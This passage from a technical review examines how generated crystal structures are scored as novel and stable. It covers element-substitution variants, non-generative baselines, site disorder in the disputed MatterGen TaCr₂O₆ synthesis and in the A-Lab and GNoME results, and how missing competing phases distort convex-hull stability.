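Caesium lead iodide, CsPbI₃, shows how easy this rule is to satisfy. Its cubic form is a perovskite, an arrangement shared by hundreds of compounds with the general formula ABX₃. Putting three different elements, chosen from 80, on its three kinds of site gives 80 × 79 × 78 = 492,960 formulas. Most of them make no chemical sense, but every one missing from the database would count as novel, even though they all have the same arrangement. If the new elements resemble the old ones, the energy often stays close to the hull. Relaxing a crystal made by such a swap gives a substitution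 variant.

A material can be new in its composition, atomic arrangement or function. Swapping elements changes the composition, usually keeps the arrangement, and may or may not change the function. The ordinary novelty test does not distinguish between these kinds of novelty.

### Trying to undo the swap

Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, tested how many generated crystals a chemist could have reached by swapping elements in the training data. For each generated crystal G, their workflow has four steps:

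1. Compare G with every training crystal, using StructureMatcher's default tolerances. If one matches, G is a duplicate.
2. Otherwise, ignore the elements and look for training crystals with a similar arrangement. One search runs StructureMatcher with all atoms treated as the same element. The other looks for the same space group and the same Wyckoff labels, which record the kinds of symmetry site that the atoms occupy.
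3. Rank these candidates by how chemically similar their elements are to G's, and keep the best three from each search.
4. Put G's elements into the candidates, relax them with a machine-learned potential, and compare the results with G. If one matches, G is a substitution variant. If none does, G is unmatched.

The third step uses the modified Pettifor scale, which puts 103 elements in a line so that those which often replace each other in known crystals stand close together. The cost of turning training crystal T into G is the average number of places that the atoms move along this line:

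C(G, T) = (1/N) Σᵢ |s(Gᵢ) − s(Tᵢ)|

Here N is the number of atoms in the cell, and s is an element's place on the scale. Iodine, bromine, chlorine and fluorine are consecutive on the scale, in that order. Changing CsPbI₃ to CsPbBr₃ moves three of the five atoms by one place, so the formula gives 0.6. Changing it to CsPbF₃ moves them by three places, which gives 1.8.

Negishi and Walsh took 10,000 crystals from each of five generators trained on MP-20. They discarded those that failed basic chemistry checks, relaxed the rest, and kept the ones within 0.1 eV per atom of the Materials Project's hull. They also ran the test on the real crystals in the MP-20 test set. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of non-duplicates that are substitution variants. All non-duplicates would pass an ordinary novelty test.

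| Source | Duplicate | Substitution variant | Unmatched | Variants among the "novel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% | 76% |
| WyckoffTransformer | 26.6% | 59.7% | 13.7% | 81% |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3% | 80.3% | 11.4% | 88% |
| Crystalite | 29.6% | 60.5% | 9.9% | 86% |
| DiffCSP++ | 28.7% | 63.0% | 8.3% | 88% |
| MP-20 test set | 5.4% | 88.4% | 6.2% | 93% |

Between 81% and 92% of each generator's crystals were duplicates or substitution variants. Loose tolerances explain little of this. When Negishi and Walsh cut all of StructureMatcher's tolerances to a quarter of their original values, MatterGen's unmatched share rose only from 18.9% to 23.1%. When the study was done in June 2026, Crystalite had the highest mSUN on the public leaderboard of LeMat-GenBench, a benchmark run by Betala and colleagues, but nine in ten of its crystals were duplicates or substitution variants.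 Chemeleon2's developers had used reinforcement learning to steer it away from known crystals. It had by far the fewest duplicates of the five generators, but its unmatched share was unremarkable, so the training seems mainly to have replaced duplicates with substitution variants.

The held-out crystals were rated even less original than the generated ones, with 93.8% in the first two classes. Some were duplicates of training crystals, and 4.2% still matched one when the tolerances were halved, which suggests a flaw in how MP-20 was divided. The database also contains many substitution variants because chemists have long found new compounds by replacing elements in old ones. A high share of variants is therefore normal for a list of materials and doesn't mean that the list is worthless.

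### Where the generators go beyond swaps

Most of the unmatched crystals have low symmetry. About 1% of MatterGen's tetragonal and hexagonal crystals were unmatched, and none of its cubic ones were. MatterGen leads the table largely because it produces more low-symmetry crystals. Within a single crystal system, the unmatched shares for DiffCSP++ and WyckoffTransformer were similar to or higher than MatterGen's.

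MatterGen has not run out of new cubic arrangements to generate. Negishi and Walsh counted every combination of Wyckoff labels that symmetry allows with up to 20 atoms in the primitive cell. There are 2,519 for cubic crystals, and 120 of them appear in the training set. A MatterGen sample as large as the training set added three. Many of the others may be impossible to fill with real atoms, so the low coverage alone doesn't show how many possible structures MatterGen missed. But 43 of the combinations missing from both sets occur in measured crystals recorded in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of such measurements.

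Negishi and Walsh suggest that the models memorise training examples where they are sparse and blend them where they are plentiful. The training set has many oxides and fluorides, in which metal atoms sit inside cages of oxygen or fluorine that join at corners, edges or faces. A model can learn the cages and connect them in a new way. Oxygen appears in 39.7% of MatterGen's unmatched crystals but in 13.5% of its duplicates and variants.

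The label "unmatched" overstates how new some of these crystals are. One was a training crystal with a nickel atom removed, and another was two training crystals stacked together. Older search programs routinely make both kinds of change. The workflow also tries at most six candidates per crystal, so it will miss some swaps.

However, the workflow starts with G's elements and structure, then checks whether a swap leads to G. A chemist without G would have to choose among a vast number of swaps. Negishi and Walsh acknowledge that they measured which crystals substitution can reach and left open how efficiently it finds them. Measuring that efficiency would require a head-to-head comparison.

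### Substitution without a generator

*Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals* (Szymanski and Bartel, 2025) compares four generators with two methods that involve no generative model.

Random enumeration picks one of 1,783 known prototypes, which are atomic arrangements that many compounds can share, and fills it with three to five random elements. It keeps the result only if the charges can balance. For example, manganese, iron and sulphur can fill the spinel prototype in six ways, but the charges can balance only in Mn₂FeS₄ and Fe₂MnS₄.

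Data-driven ion exchange starts from a stable compound in the Materials Project and replaces one or more of its ions. A statistical model built from the ICSD estimates how likely one ion is to replace another without changing the structure, and the method skips swaps with a probability of 0.001 or less. Replacing one ion in CaTiO₃ can produce SrTiO₃, and replacing all three can produce SrZrS₃.

Szymanski and Bartel ran each method until it had produced 500 crystals absent from the Materials Project, then computed their energies with DFT. The two stability columns cover only these crystals.

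| Method | Novel | At or below hull | Within 0.1 eV per atom | No known prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random enumeration | 98.6% | 1.4% | 8.2% | 0% |
| Ion exchange | 72.4% | 9.2% | 58.4% | 0% |
| CrystaLLM | 98.2% | 2.4% | 12.8% | 1.0% |
| CDVAE | 96.0% | 1.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| FTCP | 38.2% | 2.0% | 20.0% | 1.8% |
| MatterGen | 91.8% | 3.0% | 17.8% | 7.2% |

Ion exchange scores somewhat lower than MatterGen on novelty, but its higher stability more than compensates. Multiplying the columns shows that, ignoring repeats, about 42% of all ion exchange proposals were both novel and within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, compared with about 16% for MatterGen. At the strict threshold, the shares were 6.7% and 2.8%. More training data narrows the gap. A MatterGen model trained on a larger dataset put 5.4% of its novel crystals at or below the hull, up from 3.0%.

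Ion exchange was also faster than MatterGen, taking 3.45 seconds per crystal on one core of a laptop, compared with MatterGen's 9.22 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. FTCP was much faster than both, at 0.03 seconds, but most of its crystals were already in the Materials Project.

The generators' advantage is in the last column. Neither baseline can produce a new prototype, because both start from known ones. The generators together produced about 90 crystals with new prototypes, and none was at or below the hull. This is only weak evidence that crystals with new prototypes are less stable. If they were as stable as each generator's other crystals, we would expect only two stable ones and have roughly a one in eight chance of seeing none.

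Ion exchange also loses its lead when a fast filter is applied before DFT. Szymanski and Bartel used CHGNet, a machine-learned potential, to discard crystals it predicted to be unstable. The share at or below the hull rose from 9.2% to 15.2% for ion exchange, from 2.4% to 17.0% for CrystaLLM and from 2.0% to 22.4% for FTCP. MatterGen and CDVAE gained much less, probably because CHGNet's energies for their crystals were off by about 0.155 eV per atom on average, compared with 0.047 eV for ion exchange.

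### How filtering shaped the benchmark's baselines

Betala and colleagues included the same two strategies in their benchmark, and the results look quite different.

| Source | Novel | Stable | Metastable | SUN | mSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 70.5% | 0.5% | 36.0% | 0.1% (2) | 15.8% |
| Random enumeration | 94.5% | 0.1% | 15.8% | 0.1% (3) | 14.1% |
| Ion substitution | 1.4% | 7.5% | 78.9% | 0.0% (1) | 1.2% |

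Random enumeration cannot produce a new arrangement of atoms, yet it scored a higher mSUN than 11 of the 12 generators. Only MatterGen scored higher, by about 43 structures in 2,500, and two methods with equal true rates would differ by at least that much about one time in eleven. MatterGen produced more than twice as many metastable crystals, but fewer than half of them were new to LeMat-Bulk. Nearly nine in ten of the metastable crystals from random enumeration were new, because their formulas were random.

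Betala and colleagues filtered the randomly enumerated crystals during generation, using CHGNet to keep only those predicted to lie within 0.1 eV per atom of the Materials Project's hull. The 14.1% is therefore a score for random enumeration plus a filter, whereas MatterGen's crystals had been relaxed but not selected in this way. Every enumerated crystal had passed the filter, but the benchmark placed only 15.8% of them in the metastable range. Betala and colleagues attribute this low share to LeMat-Bulk's fuller set of competing compounds. CHGNet's errors must have contributed too, because Szymanski and Bartel found that they averaged 0.139 eV per atom on randomly enumerated crystals, which is more than the filter's 0.1 eV threshold.

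Betala and colleagues selected the ion-substitution set more strictly. They drew it from an existing dataset of substituted compounds, already relaxed with DFT, and kept only those exactly on the hull. Its 78.9% metastable share mostly reflects that selection and would be lower for raw output. Its 1.4% novelty rate understates how many new materials the method can produce, because LeMat-Bulk had come to include nearly all of these compounds by the time of the test. When Szymanski and Bartel generated a fresh set by ion exchange, 62.8% of the crystals were absent from the Materials Project, the ICSD and Alexandria, a database of over 4.5 million computed structures that is also a source for LeMat-Bulk.

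Betala and colleagues conclude that the best generators are beginning to balance stability and novelty better than either baseline. MatterGen's unfiltered output partly supports this. But random enumeration matched that output after a filtering step that takes seconds, so the advantage is small in practice.

### Generated crystals on a map of past discoveries

Another way to judge a proposed material is to measure how far it is from what laboratories have made. Nguyen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery*, turned 167,500 ICSD entries into numerical fingerprints and sorted them into groups of similar crystals. They made maps using only entries published up to 1990, 2000 or 2010, and placed later discoveries and computed proposals on them. A crystal counts as inside a group if it falls within the distance from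 the group's centre that includes 95% of existing members.

| Source, on the 2010 map | Inside a known group | Formula in the ICSD since 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Later experimental discoveries | 60.6% | (reference) |
| MatterGen, 386 published crystals | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| GNoME, 5,000 published crystals | 36.4% | 0.0% |
| Materials Project, theoretical entries | 35.8% | 21.8% |

GNoME's and MatterGen's proposals both lie farther from past experiments than later experimental discoveries do. GNoME's are about as far from them as the Materials Project's theoretical entries, most of which come from conventional computing, so the distance is not unique to AI. The percentages depend heavily on how finely the crystals are grouped. MatterGen's ranged from 43% to 71% under other settings, but the experimental discoveries always ranked first and MatterGen second.

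These results seem to contradict the substitution study, in which most of MatterGen's crystals were close relatives of known ones. Much of the conflict probably comes from the fingerprint, which includes the atomic number, size and electronegativity of each element as well as the geometry. Swapping elements therefore changes a crystal's fingerprint even if the arrangement of atoms stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues compared crystals with the same proportions of elements and the gap remained, but the elements themselves could still differ. They did not swap elements in a known crystal and measure how much its fingerprint changed, which would settle the question.

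GNoME's formulas suggest that its materials differ from known ones largely in composition. None of the 5,000 formulas appears in the ICSD since 1980, and only 3.6% use a set of elements found together there. Yet 76.8% have familiar proportions, such as one to one to three. Nguyen and colleagues infer that GNoME's novelty lies in which elements fill the positions of ordinary prototypes. That goes a little too far, since crystals with the same proportions can have different arrangements. The 5,000 were also selected from about 380,000 structures by a rule that is not fully described.

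### New in composition, in arrangement or in function

A strong argument for counting substitution variants as discoveries is that excluding them all would rule out most of what chemists have found. Nguyen and colleagues found that 82.9% of newly reported formulas joined an existing group of structures. The share of entries that started a new group fell from 40.2% in the 1930s to 2.6% in the 2010s. Computational searches by ion exchange have also identified several hundred stable perovskites.

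A swap can even produce a new function. Lanthanum manganite was a well-studied compound when, in 1994, researchers reported that films with calcium in place of some of the lanthanum changed their electrical resistance a thousandfold in a magnetic field. The group containing such manganites had four ICSD entries before that year and gained about 22 a year in the decade after it. (These compounds mix two elements on one site, which causes a separate scoring problem that the next section covers.)

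The argument against crediting a generator for swaps is that ion exchange could have proposed the same variants on a laptop, even if they may be good materials. If a paper claims that its model explores beyond existing methods, variants don't support that claim, and a novelty score that includes them overstates what the model adds. It would be fairer to report separately the share of structures that match no known structure even with elements swapped, and to run ion exchange under the same filters, reference set and threshold.

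The table shows how the two tests treat different kinds of novelty.

| Case | What is new | Ordinary novelty test | Substitution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perovskite with an untried set of elements | Composition | Novel | Substitution variant |
| Rock-salt ZnO, if only wurtzite ZnO is on record | Arrangement, for this formula | Novel | Probably a variant, since other oxides have the rock-salt arrangement |
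| An oxide with cages joined in an unseen pattern | Composition and arrangement | Novel | Unmatched |
| A known crystal with a newly found use | Function | Known | Duplicate |

Neither test measures function. Generators can target a chosen property, and Szymanski and Bartel found that FTCP did this well for a band gap near 3 eV. The band gap is the energy needed to free an electron to carry current, and it largely determines which light a material absorbs. Of FTCP's novel crystals, 61.4% came within 0.5 eV of the target, compared with 37.2% for ion exchange. But only 3.0% of FTCP's were stable, compared with 15.2% for ion exchange, which therefore probably produced more crystals that were both stable and on target.

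A material can also be important without being new in composition or atomic arrangement. After the discovery of graphene, a single sheet of carbon atoms, many researchers turned to thin sheets of other layered crystals, including compounds of metals with sulphur or selenium. Nguyen and colleagues found almost no trace of this surge in research in the ICSD, where the relevant group grew by 0.4 entries a year before 2010 and 0.5 a year afterwards. Growth barely changed because the bulk crystals were already in the database, so a generator that proposed them in 2009 would have scored zero for novelty.

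## How can a known disordered material pass as a new ordered one?

In the calcium-doped manganites of the previous section, lanthanum and calcium randomly share one kind of site. Crystallographers therefore record the site's average composition, such as 70% lanthanum and 30% calcium. These fractions are called partial occupancies. A crystal with randomly shared sites is disordered, while an ordered crystal has a single element at each site.

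Nearly all crystal generators, including MatterGen, can output only ordered crystals. When one reproduces a disordered material, it must assign a specific element to each site, which gives the crystal a regular pattern that the real one lacks. The output can then pass a novelty test even though chemists have known the material for decades.

Disorder is common in real materials. In *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025) found that different elements share sites in 74,610 of the 219,719 measured crystals they examined in the ICSD, about a third. Ordered crystals most often contain three elements and disordered ones four, since each extra element could also share a site. Searches for unrecorded formulas tend to move towards those with four or five elements, where disorder is most likely.

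### One disordered crystal, many ordered cells

A DFT calculation requires a whole atom on every site, because its inputs include each nucleus's charge and the number of electrons. It can't handle a site that is one-third tantalum and two-thirds chromium. Researchers can use an average atom for the site, but this loses the effect that neighbouring atoms have on each other. They can also compute many large cells with different random arrangements, but that takes too much computing time for a search through thousands of materials. Computed databases therefore usually contain small ordered cells that stand in for the disordered crystal.

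A disordered material with the rutile structure, that of a common titanium dioxide mineral, can have many ordered stand-ins. Rutile's unit cell has two metal sites and four oxygen atoms. If a third of the metal atoms are tantalum and the rest chromium, two sites are too few to hold whole atoms in that proportion. Stacking three cells gives six metal sites, which two tantalum and four chromium atoms can fill in 15 ways. Only three of these are distinct, because the others are the same crystals seen from a different angle or starting point. Stacking six cells gives 495 ways, including repeats.

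StructureMatcher treats the three crystals as different. They have the same formula and their atoms occupy the same positions, but StructureMatcher pairs only atoms of the same element. However two of the crystals are aligned, some tantalum atom in one sits where the other has chromium. The next metal site is 3.04 Å away, which is more than the default site tolerance of about 0.67 Å for this structure. A generator that proposed all three would get credit for three unique materials, and for three novel ones if the database contained none of them.

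Ordered versions of the same disordered material can also have different formulas. MatterGen proposed MnFe₇O₈, MnFe₈O₉ and MnFe₉O₁₀, which an ordinary test would count as three compounds. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni and colleagues matched all three to a single disordered manganese iron oxide in the ICSD.

### How heat favours disorder

The convex hull compares energies at absolute zero, but laboratories often make oxides above 1,000 °C. At those temperatures a material settles into the state with the lowest free energy, F = E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature and S the entropy. Entropy rises with the number of ways to arrange the atoms, so a random mixture has more entropy than any single ordered pattern, and this lowers its free energy more as the temperature rises.

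If the atoms mix completely at random, the entropy per shared site is

S = −k Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the share of element i on the site and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. For shares of one-third and two-thirds, the sum gives S = 0.637k. At 1,500 K, kT is 0.129 eV, so mixing lowers the free energy by 0.637 × 0.129 = 0.082 eV per metal atom. An oxide with the formula MO₂ has three atoms for each metal atom, which makes the reduction 0.027 eV per atom.

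Suppose the best ordered arrangement has an energy 0.015 eV per atom below that of the random mixture. DFT would favour the ordered crystal, but at 1,500 K the mixture would have the lower free energy, by 0.012 eV per atom. At room temperature, mixing lowers the free energy by only about 0.005 eV per atom, so the ordered crystal would again be more stable. By then, however, the atoms move too slowly to rearrange, so the disorder can survive cooling. The formula gives an upper limit because real atoms keep some preference for particular neighbours, which lowers the entropy.

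A correction of 0.027 eV is small compared with the 0.1 eV cut-off that many groups use for stability, but it matters at the stricter cut-off of zero. A hull made from DFT energies includes no disordered phases, so an ordered crystal can lie on it even if a random mixture forms in the furnace instead.

### MatterGen's TaCr₂O₆

The most closely examined case is the one MatterGen proposal that its developers managed to make. Zeni and colleagues used MatterGen to generate 32,768 structures, aiming for a chosen bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed from all sides). They kept the oxides, then removed high-energy crystals, duplicates, matches to their reference set and crystals with unstable vibrations. Experts chose four of the remaining 75.

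One of the four attempts succeeded. Zeni and colleagues milled chromium powder with tantalum oxide, using two chromium atoms for each tantalum atom, and heated pellets of the mixture at 1,500 °C for 36 hours. MatterGen had predicted TaCr₂O₆ with the metals in a regular pattern, the most symmetrical of the three arrangements above. The product had the rutile structure, but its metals were mixed at random. Zeni and colleagues reported this disorder in their reply to the referees, published with *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, and still called the material novel.

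The ordered prediction lies 0.024 eV per atom above the hull. At 1,500 °C (1,773 K), ideal mixing lowers the free energy by 0.032 eV per atom, so disorder may help explain why the furnace produced a compound that is slightly unstable according to DFT. This comparison isn't proof, because arranging the atoms randomly also raises the energy, and competing phases may be disordered too.

Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the product was a known material. Chemists first reported a tantalum chromium oxide with equal amounts of the two metals in 1971, and another group solved its structure in 1972. This oxide is also a disordered rutile, and its cell edges differ from those of MatterGen's compound by less than 0.1% in one direction and 0.6% in the other. The published structures look different until one is rotated by 90 degrees. They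 then coincide, with the oxygen atoms about 0.05 Å apart, which Juelsholt puts within the measurement error.

He then refitted the original X-ray diffraction data, which record how strongly the powder scatters X-rays at each angle. The last two rows of the table come from the two sets of results by simple arithmetic.

| | Zeni and colleagues | Juelsholt |
|---|---|---|
| Composition of the main material | Ta₀.₃₃Cr₀.₆₇O₂ | Ta₀.₄₃Cr₀.₅₇O₂ |
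| Leftover chromium oxide, by weight | 2% | 10% |
| Misfit to the data (χ², lower is better) | 3.596 | 1.508 |
| Chromium atoms per tantalum atom in the whole sample | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Average charge on chromium, if tantalum is 5+ | 3.5+ | 3.25+ |

Juelsholt traces the disagreement to the atomic displacement parameters, which describe how far atoms move around their average positions. The original fit set them to zero, which is impossible because atoms always move. Movement weakens the diffraction peaks, and so does replacing a heavy element with a lighter one. A fit that leaves out movement therefore has to account for weak peaks in some other way, which can distort the composition. The original fit may not have measured the composition at all, since Zeni and colleagues describe building the disordered model with 67% chromium and 33% tantalum on the metal sites, the proportions in MatterGen's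 prediction.

The new composition is also uncertain. Juelsholt got physically sensible displacements only by adding a correction for the diffraction instrument, whose details the original paper does not give. He says his composition could be wrong and recommends measuring the sample again. The composition doesn't depend much on the displacements, though, since fixing them at a very low but non-zero value moved the tantalum share only from 0.43 to 0.41.

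The ingredients contained two chromium atoms per tantalum atom, which is close to the ratio in both analyses, so they don't show which is right. The charges slightly favour Juelsholt's analysis. A referee had objected that TaCr₂O₆ would need tantalum with an unstable 6+ charge if all its chromium had the usual 3+ charge. Zeni and colleagues responded with measurements showing both Cr³⁺ and the less common Cr⁴⁺. Their composition requires half of the chromium to be Cr⁴⁺, Juelsholt's requires about a quarter, and the compound from 1971 requires none.

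Zeni and colleagues compared their diffraction data with several alternatives, including TaCrO₄, which has the same composition as Ta₀.₅Cr₀.₅O₂. But they tried TaCrO₄ only with a different symmetry, so the comparison did not include the disordered rutile from 1972.

### Is a new composition a new material?

Nobody seems to have reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆ before, but tantalum chromium oxides form a solid solution, in which the proportions of the two metals can vary continuously without changing the basic structure. According to Juelsholt, the rutile structure persists from pure CrO₂ until tantalum makes up about 65% of the metal. A chemist could pick any point in that range and claim a new formula.

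Juelsholt would count a new point as a discovery if nobody had explored that combination of elements or that part of the range, or if the exact proportions gave an unusually good property. TaCr₂O₆ doesn't meet the first condition. On the property, he argues that a good model should have proposed the known compound first, because its bulk modulus is 181 gigapascals (GPa), compared with 169 GPa for MatterGen's. This argument is weak because Zeni and colleagues asked for specific values, up to 200 GPa, and removed known crystals before choosing what to make. Juelsholt also treats bulk modulus as a measure of hardness, which is a different property.

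Zeni and colleagues say it is an open question whether two solid solutions with different proportions are distinct materials, and they choose to count them separately. TaCr₂O₆ is new by that rule, but the rule also makes novelty very easy to achieve in any system where two metals mix. The case for novelty is even weaker if the sample they made was closer to the 1971 compound than to the prediction.

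### Training data and reference data

Juelsholt's title says that MatterGen predicts compounds from its training dataset, which conflates two collections. MatterGen was trained only on ordered crystals. These included at least three TaCrO₄ cells with the rutile framework, two from the Materials Project and one from Alexandria. The cells are stand-ins of the kind described above. MatterGen had therefore been trained on tantalum and chromium together in this structure, but TaCr₂O₆ has a different formula, so it is not a copy of any of the three.

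After generation, Zeni and colleagues judged novelty against a reference set to which they had added 117,652 disordered ICSD crystals, including the 1972 structure of the disordered compound. The novelty test still passed the generated crystal. This failure matters most for the score because the test had the right entry available.

Juelsholt looked for other known compounds among MatterGen's public predictions and found none apart from some iron-based oxides. Zeni and colleagues had already acknowledged that these were probably ordered versions of disordered rock salts. One of them, Mn₅Fe₃O₈, has a cell 1.965 times as long as it is wide. Setting the ratio to exactly 2 makes its calculated diffraction pattern identical to that of the disordered version, because manganese and iron scatter X-rays almost equally.

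A referee pointed out that chemists had made another of the four synthesis targets, Cr₂MoO₆, under high pressure in 1978. It had passed as novel because the ICSD does not list it, so a better matcher would not have helped. Juelsholt did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, and his paper does not include their response to his criticisms.

### How the ordered-disordered matcher works

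MatterGen's developers knew about the problem. In the first round of review, a referee said that checking for a crystal in an ordered database was not enough to establish novelty. They responded by building a matcher that allows for disorder. It compares two ordered crystals with the same formula as follows:

1. Run the usual StructureMatcher. If the crystals match, stop.
2. Look for elements that could share a site. Their electronegativities must differ by no more than 1, and their atomic radii by less than 30% of the average radius. These limits cover 95% of the pairs that share sites in the ICSD's disordered crystals.
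3. If no elements qualify, declare the crystals different.
4. Otherwise, turn one of the crystals into a disordered version, in which the qualifying elements share their sites in proportion to their amounts.
5. Check whether the other crystal is an ordered version of this mixture, allowing for larger cells.

When the second crystal is a disordered ICSD entry, a match requires only the last step. The formulas can then differ, but the relative proportion of each element must agree within 10%.

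The new matcher lowered MatterGen's scores. Its effect was largest for magnets, because iron, cobalt and nickel mix easily. SUN in this table uses the cut-off of 0.1 eV per atom above the hull.

| MatterGen result | StructureMatcher | Ordered-disordered matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Novel, among 1 million crystals | 68% | 61% |
| Unique, among 1 million crystals | 86% | 80% |
| SUN | 44% | 39% |
| SUN crystals when targeting strong magnetism | 248 | 59 |
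| SUN crystals when targeting strong magnetism and a secure supply of elements | 107 | 49 |

About three-quarters of the apparent discoveries in the fourth row were repeats or ordered versions of known mixtures. This correction may still miss some of them. When Zeni and colleagues examined ten crystals from a similar search for magnets, eight were ordered versions of a well-known iron-cobalt alloy. They say these probably counted as novel only because the databases lacked those ordered cells.

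### Why TaCr₂O₆ still passed

The chemistry rules can't explain why the match was missed. Tantalum and chromium have similar radii and electronegativities, so the matcher would have allowed them to share a site.

The formula check is the likely cause. The matcher compares two ordered crystals only if their formulas are identical, so it never compared TaCr₂O₆ with the ordered TaCrO₄ cells. The disordered entry had to be within the 10% limit, but its composition was too different. Tantalum makes up one-sixth of the atoms in TaCrO₄ but one-ninth in TaCr₂O₆, which is a third less, and chromium's share is a third higher. Even Juelsholt's refined composition differs from the 1972 entry by 14%, so the compound he thinks the laboratory made would also have counted as novel.

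This explanation relies on the stated rule, because Zeni and colleagues don't report how the matcher handled the entry. They may have applied the rule more loosely in places, since their list of rediscovered materials matches Fe₁₅Ni, which is 6.25% nickel, to an alloy with 5% nickel, a relative difference of 25%. If the limit meant ten percentage points of the whole formula, TaCrO₄ would have been close enough to compare, and the matcher's failure to match it would need another explanation.

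The matcher's benchmark could not have exposed a problem with the limit. Zeni and colleagues generated 24,256 ordered versions of 1,196 disordered alloys and checked whether the matcher could trace each one to its source. It made no mistakes. But each ordered version was built with the right proportions, so the test included no neighbouring compositions in a solid solution, such as TaCr₂O₆ and TaCrO₄. Zeni and colleagues warn that false matches were unlikely because only 32 of the alloys shared a formula with another.

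Widening the limit would catch more known mixtures, but it would also reject some new compounds whose proportions resemble those of a known one. It might be more useful to report the nearest known disordered composition in the same structure for each novel crystal and let the reader judge.

Other groups can't easily repeat the full test, because the disordered entries in the ICSD, a proprietary database, require a licence. In *CrystalGRW*, Tangsongcharoen, Pakornchote and colleagues (2025) judged the novelty of their generator's crystals without those entries. They report a SUN of 37.7% and describe it as comparable to MatterGen's 38.6%. MatterGen's score comes from the stricter test, which lowered it by about five percentage points, so its lead would probably be larger if both generators were tested the same way.

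### The A-Lab dispute

Researchers had argued about disorder in laboratory discoveries before MatterGen's paper appeared. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of compounds that computers had predicted. Leeman and colleagues replied in 2024 that many of the products were probably known disordered materials.

In Jakob and colleagues' comparison of the two papers, Leeman and colleagues had analysed 35 of the 36 compounds marked as successes, and 23 of those 35, about two-thirds, had a known disordered phase with the same composition. The A-Lab targets were ordered crystals from the Materials Project. If a robot heats the right mix of elements and gets a disordered product, the product will match the predicted composition but not the predicted arrangement of atoms. Telling the ordered material from the disordered one requires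 evidence of order, such as the extra diffraction peaks that a regular arrangement can produce.

Jakob and colleagues counted a compound among the 23 if it had a known disordered phase and the A-Lab team had shown no evidence of order. They did not prove that the 23 samples were disordered. But the burden of proof is on those claiming a discovery, and a known phase with the same composition is the obvious alternative to rule out. *Nature* has since corrected the A-Lab paper, according to a January 2026 *Chemical & Engineering News* item that Juelsholt cites.

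### Cheetham and Seshadri on GNoME

The same problem appears on a much larger scale in GNoME, whose developers listed 384,870 predicted compounds as stable. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, chemists at the University of California, reviewed a sample in 2024. According to The Stack (2024), a technology news site, they complained that many entries depend on an ordering of metal ions that are "unlikely to be ordered in the real world". They also found that a large fraction of the compounds adopt structures already in the ICSD.

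Cheetham and Seshadri examined ten random entries. Jakob and colleagues report that, for all ten, related materials in the ICSD suggested that the predicted order was artificial. Ten is a small sample, but the result is informative if the entries were truly chosen at random. If only 70% of the database had this problem, all ten would have it less than 3% of the time.

They also objected to the word "materials". In their view, a compound becomes a material only when it has a demonstrated function, so GNoME had reported a list of proposed compounds and no new materials. A chemist could reject that definition and still accept their point about disorder, which is more serious for the scores because it implies that a known disordered material can appear in the list as a new stable compound.

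### Predicting disorder from the formula

Jakob and colleagues trained a model to flag this problem before anyone runs a compute-intensive calculation. Given a formula, it estimates the probability that the elements will share sites. They used 118,684 ICSD crystals measured at room temperature and ordinary pressure, of which 35% were disordered. They left out crystals whose only disorder was in the atoms' positions, such as those with molecules that can point in several directions.

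They compared four methods on crystals held back from training:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Call every crystal ordered | 65% |
| Find the two elements in the formula most likely to share a site | 75% |
| Neural network that averages the elements | 84% |
| Neural network that reads the elements in sequence | 90% |

The last two start from numerical descriptions of each element's chemistry. The best one takes as input the elements in order of electronegativity, along with their proportions, so it can learn that a pair of metals mixes in some compounds and stays ordered in others. Adding information about the sites' geometry improved it only slightly.

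The 90% is probably somewhat too high for formulas the model hasn't seen. Jakob and colleagues split the crystals at random, but the 118,684 entries contain only 79,788 different formulas, so some formulas in the test set must also have appeared in training, where the model could have learned the answer.

The model performed worse on the A-Lab compounds, flagging 16 of the 23 (70%) that have known disordered phases. It also flagged TaCr₂O₆ and nine of the ten GNoME entries that Cheetham and Seshadri had examined. The GNoME result is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the model flags most of that database.

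The model predicts disorder in 80% to 84% of GNoME's compounds, compared with 39% to 47% of the Materials Project entries that have no counterpart in the ICSD. The lower figure in each range comes from a cautious setting that wrongly flagged just under 5% of ordered crystals in the ICSD test. Jakob and colleagues suggest that GNoME's share is so high partly because it contains many compounds with four or more elements, and partly because its developers avoided formulas already in ordered databases. They warn that the estimate is quite uncertain because GNoME's formulas are unlike the ones the model learned from.

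A disorder flag means that the ordered cell and its energy may poorly describe what a laboratory would make. It does not show that the compound is already known, since a disordered material can be new. The next step is to search for known mixtures of the same elements and to model the disorder directly, for example by using a machine-learned potential to sample many atomic arrangements in a large cell.

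Another approach is to let the generator propose shared sites itself. Jakob and colleagues point to Dis-CSP, a model by Petersen and colleagues trained on the ICSD to generate both ordered and disordered crystal files. Its proposals could in principle be compared directly with known mixtures, without first inventing an ordered pattern. The shortage of data on disordered crystals outside the ICSD limits both this model and the formula-based one.

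## How can a structure be scored as stable when it is not?

Energy above hull compares a candidate only with the competing phases the evaluator has included, at the energies the evaluator has assigned them. If a competitor is missing or its energy is wrong, an unstable crystal can count as stable. For example, an ordered crystal can lie on the hull even though a random mixture forms in the furnace, because the hull contains no disordered phases.

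### Missing competitors

In the example from the first section, A₃B has an energy of −0.20 eV per atom and lies 0.05 above the hull, because its atoms would have lower energy as a mixture of pure A and AB. If AB is deleted from the reference set, only the pure metals remain, both at zero, so the hull at A₃B's composition rises from −0.25 to 0. A₃B now lies 0.20 eV per atom below the hull and counts as very stable, although the crystal itself has not changed.

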